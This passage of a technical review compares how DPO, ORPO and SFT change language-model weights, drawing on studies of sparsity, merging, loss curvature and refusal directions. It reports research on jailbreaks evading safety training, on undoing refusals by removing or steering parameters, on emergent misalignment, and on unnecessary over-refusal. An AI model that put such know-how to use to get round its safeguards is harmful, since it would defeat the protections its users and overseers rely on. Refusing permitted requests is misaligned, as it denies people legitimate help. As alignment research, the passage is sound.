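The angle between two weight changes did not predict how well they would merge. DPO and KTO were the closest in direction, but their linear merge lost slightly more proactivity than the linear merge of ORPO and DPO. Shrinkage better explains what the ORPO and DPO merge lost, since those losses disappeared when spherical merging preserved the size of the change. But it doesn't explain why the merges of two DPO models lost proactivity with either technique. With so few prompts, differences of a few points could also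 be noise.

Spherical merging worked only after Motyka and colleagues merged the normalisation layers linearly. These layers rescale the model's internal signals, and their weights had hardly changed during training.

### How many weights change?

DPO often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training and counted the weights that had not visibly changed. It includes two of the few direct measurements of ORPO's weight changes.

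| Training | Model | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | Tulu 3 and Eurus 2 models | about 6–15% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | 7.7% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B, "beta" version | 76.9% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B, "alpha" version | 53.2% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91.2% |

Mukherjee and colleagues' main results include only one ORPO model, in which 76.9% of the weights were unchanged. The other ORPO model appears in an appendix, and its share of unchanged weights is below the paper's headline range of roughly 70% to 95%.

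The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers. In the Tulu 3 8B DPO model, the change had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so the change, though sparse, was not confined to a few directions. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained a DPO model, allowing only the weights that had changed in full training to change again. In the retrained model, 94.0% of the final weights matched those from full training, and it scored slightly higher on average. In two DPO runs with different seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

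Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to produce. The contrast between the two kinds of SFT in the table supports this, as does Zephyr, which they classify as DPO on unfamiliar data. ORPO fits this explanation less well. Both ORPO models started from the base version of Mistral 7B, without earlier SFT to make the answers familiar, yet most of their weights did not change.

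Rounding is another possible explanation. Developers usually store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can lose changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. A weight of 0.05 has to change by about 0.0002 to be sure of showing a difference. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ a single step is about 65 times too small. The training software normally keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, but if a weight's steps partly cancel out, it can still look unchanged at the end.

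Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tested this with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the stored values did not change. They cite a finding from *RL's Razor* that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. They did not test DPO, but its low learning rates should have the same effect. Much of the difference in sparsity between SFT and DPO may therefore come from the learning rate.

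Rounding doesn't fully explain which weights change. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that sparsity largely disappears at higher learning rates, but they argue that reinforcement learning also steers changes away from a model's principal directions, the strongest components in the singular value decomposition of the original weights. In their comparisons, SFT rotated these directions substantially, while reinforcement learning barely moved them.

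A DPO version of Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern as the models trained with reinforcement learning. Its principal directions rotated only slightly, and the strengths of its components stayed almost the same. This fits the Qwen3 experiment, in which DPO preserved mathematics ability. But Zhu and colleagues did not train a matching SFT model on the same preference data, so the result doesn't show how much of the preservation is due to DPO's loss.

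### What safety training changes

Studies that use mathematics or general preference data may not show how a model learns to refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied this directly in an earlier paper, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They trained a small model on an artificial language in which each prompt combined a task with a subject. A task could be safe with one subject and unsafe with another, much as "design" is harmless before "a bicycle" but not before "a bomb". The model learned to give a special empty answer to unsafe prompts.

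One study compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model to make the unsafe answer less likely. All three made small changes to the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In each case, the changes responded mainly to unsafe prompts and added outputs in directions that the original weights hardly used.

To see why this works, suppose a layer's outputs all lie on a horizontal axis before safety training. The weight change adds a vertical component, but only for unsafe prompts. Later layers can then distinguish unsafe prompts by their vertical component, which lets the model refuse them. In the experiments, successful jailbreaks produced little of this component, so the model processed them much as it processed safe prompts. One attack that mixed safe and unsafe elements succeeded against a DPO model 97.2% of the time.

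DPO separated safe from unsafe prompts more clearly than SFT did, and made the model harder to jailbreak. This may be partly because DPO's weight change was stronger. When Jain and colleagues multiplied SFT's weight change by a factor greater than 1, without further training, the model resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe prompts well. DPO also separated the two kinds of prompt more widely at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ than at $10^{-5}$.

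Jain and colleagues compared the methods only on the artificial language. They also found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there they compared the base models with Meta's finished chat models, which had gone through several kinds of training.

These results are consistent with the near-orthogonal changes in the mathematics experiment, because Jain and colleagues compared each change with the original weights, whereas Nikolich and colleagues compared the changes with each other. Two changes can both avoid the directions that the original weights use and still be nearly orthogonal to each other. The results do complicate the claim by Zhu and colleagues that SFT targets a model's principal directions, because SFT on refusals mostly added to little-used directions. The type of training data may matter as much as the loss.

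A 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues attributed DPO's reduction of toxic text to weaker activation of a few "toxic" vectors in the MLP layers. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later questioned whether so few parts of the model are involved and found the explanation incomplete. It also cites evidence that removing a carefully chosen 3% of a model's parameters can undo its safety training. A weight change can therefore be small by every measure here and still determine whether the model refuses.

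## Do differences in the weights explain ORPO's stability or its weaker generalisation?

There is no good evidence that differences in the weights explain ORPO's stability or its weaker generalisation. None of the studies covered here measured both ORPO's weight changes and a model's persona. This explanation comes from a sentence in Nguyen and colleagues' review of earlier research, and the paper they cite for it did not test persona.

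### Tracing the claim

According to that sentence, ORPO models resist persona drift and generalise less well, "potentially due to its weight-space geometry". The cited paper, *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about merging models.

Thakkar and colleagues wanted to make specialist models safer without further training. They took two versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained on medical and financial material. Both were much less safe than Meta's own chat version of the same base model. Their method, MergeAlign, adds the chat model's weight change to the specialist's:

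$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{specialist}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in the medical model and 0.9 in the chat model, its merged value is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The whole merge takes three or four minutes on one GPU.

Thakkar and colleagues used ORPO and DPO as baselines, training each specialist with both methods using LoRA and 7,000 preference pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to two sets of harmful prompts and the average score on tests of specialist knowledge.

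| Model | Red-team prompts | BeaverTails | Specialist tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 29.7 | 67.8 | 61.4 |
| Medical, after ORPO | 45.8 | 81.5 | 59.8 |
| Medical, after DPO | 39.6 | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| Medical, merged | 98.3 | 99.7 | 61.3 |
| Financial specialist | 53.0 | 79.7 | 74.5 |
| Financial, after ORPO | 49.6 | 83.7 | 74.1 |
| Financial, after DPO | 35.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Financial, merged | 97.9 | 99.7 | 74.1 |

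ORPO raised the medical model's safety by about 15 points on average. On the financial model, it lowered one safety score by 3 points and raised the other by 4. DPO did worse than ORPO on all four safety scores and made the financial model clearly less safe.

These results don't show that ORPO generalises badly. The red-team prompts come from the same collection as the training pairs, while BeaverTails is a separate source. ORPO improved the medical model by similar amounts on both sets, and on the financial model it did better on BeaverTails.

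Thakkar and colleagues also measured the size of the difference between the models' weights. The ORPO models stayed very close to the specialists they started from, which the researchers think is probably because LoRA limits how much training can change. They call the analysis preliminary and warn that this difference might not predict performance. They didn't include SFT or DPO models, so the analysis can't show that ORPO models stay closer to their starting point than SFT or DPO models do.

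Nguyen and colleagues may have merged the findings of several papers. In the same paragraph they cite Janiak and colleagues, who did find weak generalisation with ORPO, and Vennemeyer and colleagues, who did find little persona drift. Neither of those papers measured weights.

LoRA probably also limited how much safer ORPO made the medical model. On BeaverTails, the model's safety score rose from 67.8% to 81.5% with LoRA, but to 89.6% when ORPO trained all the weights. The medical score was about a point lower with full training than with LoRA. With LoRA and a different preference dataset, Safe-RLHF, the safety score was 86.1%. The modest gain in the main results is therefore weak evidence about ORPO's loss function.

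### Four possible explanations

The idea could still be right even though the citation doesn't support it. The table lists four ways ORPO's weights might differ from those of other methods and shows whether each would explain the two findings.

| Possible difference | What to expect from ORPO | Explains a stable persona? | Explains weaker generalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update | A smaller weight change than SFT or DPO makes | Yes | Yes |
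| Direction shared with SFT | A high cosine with SFT's weight change | No, because SFT's persona drifted most | Possibly, if imitation generalises badly |
| Flatter loss surface | A loss that rises slowly when the weights move | Yes | No, because flatness should help generalisation |
| Narrow solution | Changed behaviour mainly on prompts like the training data | Yes | Yes |

### A small update

LoRA can't explain why ORPO's persona was steadier than other methods' personas. Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA for all six objectives, with the same rank, scaling factor and dropout as Thakkar and colleagues. If LoRA kept the ORPO model close to its starting point, it should have done the same for the SFT and DPO models, but both drifted.

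The few other measurements don't suggest that ORPO makes unusually small changes. In Motyka and colleagues' experiment, ORPO changed the output layer far more than DPO did. It also left fewer weights unchanged than two of the three DPO models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. The merged medical model is much further from the specialist than the ORPO model is, but it kept almost all of the specialist's medical score, while the ORPO model lost 1.6 points. Under the merging formula, the merged model differs from the specialist by exactly the chat model's weight change, and from the chat model by exactly the specialist's. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that merged models do well because they are about equally far from both models, but the equal distances show only that the two kinds of training changed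 the weights by similar amounts.

The same merging formula made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer with little loss of coding ability, but made a mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics.

A very restricted weight change can alter behaviour broadly. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 LoRA on nine layers (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A rank-1 addition to a weight matrix can respond to only one input direction and add to only one output direction.

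The small-update explanation would be easy to test on models trained with LoRA. Without further training, a researcher could scale the SFT model's weight change down to the size of the ORPO model's, then repeat the Dark Triad questionnaire and the mathematics test. If the rescaled model matched the ORPO model on both, the size of the update would be enough to explain ORPO's stability.

### Can learning rates reconcile the results on DPO?

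In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, DPO changed the weights 13 times less than SFT did. The DPO-trained model's persona still drifted in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment, but the learning rate there was 40 times higher ($2 \times 10^{-5}$ versus $5 \times 10^{-7}$).

A rough calculation suggests that this explains part of the difference. In Nikolich and colleagues' SFT runs, raising the learning rate tenfold made the weight change about three times larger. If DPO followed the same pattern, raising its learning rate 40-fold would increase its weight change about sixfold, from about 0.2 to 1.3. At the same final learning rate, SFT's change would grow from about 2.8 to 5.5. DPO's change would then be about a quarter of SFT's, which is no longer tiny.

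The calculation is only a guide, because learning rate may affect DPO differently, and DPO diverged at higher rates in Nikolich and colleagues' experiment. The persona drift that Vennemeyer and colleagues saw could therefore mean that their rate was too high for DPO, although their model kept improving at mathematics. Their batches were also much smaller, and the DPO loss they print has no reference model.

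The two results may not conflict. Nikolich and colleagues did not test persona, so their DPO model's persona could have drifted despite the small weight change. This could be tested by training with DPO at several learning rates and recording the size of the weight change and the Dark Triad score each time.

Learning rates are less help in explaining ORPO's stability, because Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same rate for ORPO and SFT.

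### A direction shared with SFT

With a small contrast weight, ORPO's loss is so close to SFT's that their weight changes should point in nearly the same direction. If the contrast term's gradient were at right angles to the SFT term's and one-twentieth as large, the cosine between ORPO's gradient and SFT's would be 0.999. The contrast term could matter more over a long training run, since the SFT gradient shrinks as the model learns the chosen answers.

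None of the studies covered here measured this cosine for SFT and ORPO models trained on the same data. The nearest evidence is from Nikolich and colleagues, who found that the weight changes from RIFT and offline GRPO had cosines of 0.97 and 0.74 with SFT's. RIFT only gives wrong solutions less weight, whereas offline GRPO makes them less likely by giving them negative weight. For example, if two of four solutions to a problem are correct, offline GRPO gives the correct ones a weight of +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4. The part of offline GRPO's weight change at right angles to SFT's was 67% as long as the whole change, and between 79% and 86% as long in the last five layers.

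At a contrast weight of 0.1, ORPO pushes the rejected answer down much less strongly than offline GRPO does, so the direction of its weight change would probably be closer to RIFT's. At a contrast weight of 0.5 or 1.0, that direction might diverge from SFT's, as offline GRPO's does, particularly in the late layers.

If ORPO and SFT move the weights in the same direction, that would fit Janiak and colleagues' suggestion that ORPO's SFT term makes it generalise badly. But the shared direction can't also explain ORPO's stable persona, because SFT caused the most persona drift in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment. To keep the persona stable, ORPO would have to move the weights less far in that direction, which is plausible because the ORPO model also learned less mathematics.

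### A flatter loss surface

A loss surface is flat where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, and sharp where they increase it a lot. Suppose moving one weight a distance $d$ from its best value raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}kd^2$, where $k$ is the curvature. A move of 0.1 adds 0.125 to the loss when $k$ is 25, but only 0.03 when $k$ is 6. A model whose safety training ended on a flat part of the surface should therefore keep its refusals better when further training moves its weights.

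Yang and colleagues apply this idea in ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimisation). They train a simple classifier on the model's activations to find a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers, then select the 1% of neurons whose output aligns most closely with it. In their tests, changes to fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss.

Training then takes two steps. ShaPO first shifts the selected weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most:

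$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient for those weights. It then calculates the gradient at the shifted point and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

On Llama 3 8B, methods with lower curvature gave better results. Curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss bends in the direction where it bends most. The win rate is the share of the model's answers that beat the dataset's chosen answers. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed for unreliable preference labels.

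| Model | Highest curvature | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.2 | 42.8% |
| DPO | 15.0 | 69.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 9.5 | 82.5% |
| ShaPO | 6.2 | 85.5% |

Yang and colleagues estimate that, for models with the same current loss, the weight change a model can tolerate before becoming unsafe is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. By that estimate, the ShaPO model could tolerate a change about 1.5 times as large as the DPO model could. Their main experiments test new prompts and mislabelled training data, so they don't check the estimate by training the models further.

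Low curvature may partly be a result of good training rather than its cause. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, and its second derivative in $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. This is 0.25 when the implicit rewards are equal, but only 0.007 when $z$ is 5. If Yang and colleagues measured curvature on this loss, any method that separates the pairs more widely would tend to look flatter.

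A separate experiment gives a better idea of what flatness contributes. Yang and colleagues added the flattening step to ordinary DPO and tested the model on four unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. Average attack success fell from 28.8% to 26.3% as scored by one judge model, and from 16.9% to 14.1% as scored by another. Flattening randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. No form of flattening helped much on familiar prompts.

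Flatness therefore seems to help a little on unfamiliar prompts. Switching from DPO to Dr. DPO without flattening reduced attack success far more, to 3.7% and 0.5%, so how the loss handles doubtful preference pairs evidently mattered more than its curvature.

The main experiments don't include ORPO, and the curvature comparison also leaves out SFT. Including SFT there would have been useful, because its average attack success on unfamiliar prompts was 64.0%, compared with 22.9% for DPO. But the SFT model was less safe than the base model even on familiar prompts, which suggests that many of the answers it was trained on were unsafe.

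A flat loss surface could explain ORPO's reported stability but not its reported weaker generalisation, because flatness should help a model both stay stable and handle unfamiliar prompts. A fair comparison would add random changes of the same size to the weights of the SFT, DPO and ORPO models and measure how quickly each one stopped refusing harmful requests. Comparing the curvature of their losses directly would be misleading because each method uses a different loss.

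### A broad or a narrow solution

Training on one kind of data can give a model a narrow habit or a broad tendency. A model trained on bad financial advice might learn to give bad advice only about money, or to be harmful in general. If ORPO usually produced narrow habits, training on mathematics would barely affect the model's persona, and learning to refuse one set of prompts would carry over less to others.

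*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* cites a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which found that in emergent misalignment, training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

The same study looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, with rates that fell smoothly, restarted or went up and down in cycles. A run with lower training loss than another but better behaviour on unrelated questions would have suggested a narrow solution. The largest such difference was small when the researchers tested with more questions. In most cases, the better a model had learned its training data, the more misaligned it became. ORPO's slower learning could therefore explain a steadier persona, even if ORPO doesn't find a narrow solution.

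All of these runs used SFT with LoRA, so a different loss might still find a narrower solution. ORPO contrasts answers to the same prompt, which could conceivably help by directing training towards what makes the chosen answer better. But DPO relies on that contrast much more heavily, and the persona drifted under DPO. ORPO's safety training has not always been narrow either, since Nguyen and colleagues' ORPO models resisted a kind of jailbreak that seems to have been missing from their training data.

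*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also offers a way to measure breadth. It compared activations before and after training, and found that they changed in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The changes were more similar when the starting model already represented the two kinds of prompt in similar ways. Researchers could make the same comparison with mathematics problems and Dark Triad items. If ORPO changed the activations for mathematics as much as SFT did but those for the Dark Triad items much less, its solution would be narrower than SFT's.

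Such results can depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, but this was largely an effect of response length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers also found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable trace inside a model. A comparison of ORPO and SFT should therefore control for response length before attributing a difference in persona to the loss function.

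### What happens inside a model when it refuses

The explanation may lie in how a trained model processes a prompt, which is hard to infer from the size or direction of its weight change. Nguyen and colleagues studied how models trained with SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO process prompts when refusing. They did not measure persona or train the models further, so their results are more relevant to how safety generalises than to ORPO's stability.

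They first found the refusal direction in each layer of each model by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then divided this difference by the typical size of an activation in that layer, because activations grow from layer to layer.

Each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. On all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. This fits the similarity between the SFT and ORPO losses, although the two directions were still about 44° apart in Gemma's late layers (cosine 0.72).

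The researchers then used activation patching to find which parts of a model cause it to refuse. They ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced the activations in one layer or component with those from a harmless prompt. The effect is 0 if the model is as likely to refuse as before, and 1 if the replacement makes it respond as it would to the harmless prompt. A negative effect means the component had been suppressing refusal.

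The table compares SFT and ORPO on each model. The last row shows how much lower ORPO's attack success rate was on WildJailbreak.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal directions in the middle layers | Least similar of the three models | Become similar again | Become similar again |
| Layers where the direction is strongest | 22–27 for both | ORPO's becomes unusually strong in the late layers | 22–30 for both |
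| Components with the most effect | SFT: an attention head; ORPO: several MLP layers | Many components with similar effects, for both | MLP layers, for both |
| ORPO's lead over SFT | 26.0 points | 40.8 points | 16.5 points |

In Llama, one attention head suppressed refusals under every method. Its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. Attention heads move information between tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest they are sensitive to wording. This could explain why role play and instructions to open cheerfully worked so well against the Llama SFT model.

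That explanation doesn't fit Gemma, where SFT and ORPO had similar patterns of components but their attack success rates differed more than on any other model. Gemma's component rankings were also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings correlated with the original at an average of only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for reasoning SFT.

The clearest internal difference between the two Gemma models is the strength of ORPO's refusal direction in the late layers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this comes from how ORPO's loss interacts with Gemma's internal representations. It could also come from the extra safety data in ORPO's training.

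### Steering the refusals

Steering tests whether the refusal direction controls behaviour. The researchers added a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it answered. They did this in two groups of layers: the "recognition" layers, where the direction is strongest, and the "execution" layers, where patching has the largest effect. The table shows results, in percent, at the highest strength they tried.

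| Model and layers steered | Attack success, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma SFT, recognition | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma SFT, execution | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Qwen SFT, recognition | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen SFT, execution | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen ORPO, recognition | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |
| Qwen ORPO, execution | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |

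On Qwen, SFT and ORPO again behaved alike in that steering the recognition layers made both models safer but badly damaged their general knowledge, while steering the execution layers did almost no damage. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that recognition layers are consistently the better place to steer, but for the Qwen ORPO model, steering the execution layers reduced attack success slightly more.

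Steering damaged Llama much more easily. At half the highest steering strength, MMLU scores fell to zero for SFT and ORPO, and to 4.0% for reasoning SFT. So whether steering could improve safety without damaging other abilities depended more on the starting model than on the training method.

Almost no attacks succeeded against Gemma's ORPO model, so the researchers steered it away from refusal instead of towards it. Over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and the MMLU score stayed at about 45%. Much of the model's over-refusal was therefore unnecessary for its safety. But steering a single attention head in the same model increased over-refusal from 30.8% to 33.2%.

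Small differences in the steering results are unreliable. Each comes from a single evaluation run, and the steering software could change a model's answers even at zero strength. Gemma's SFT model, with nothing added to its activations, had an attack success rate of 43.2% in the setup for steering whole layers and 36.0% in the setup for steering one head.
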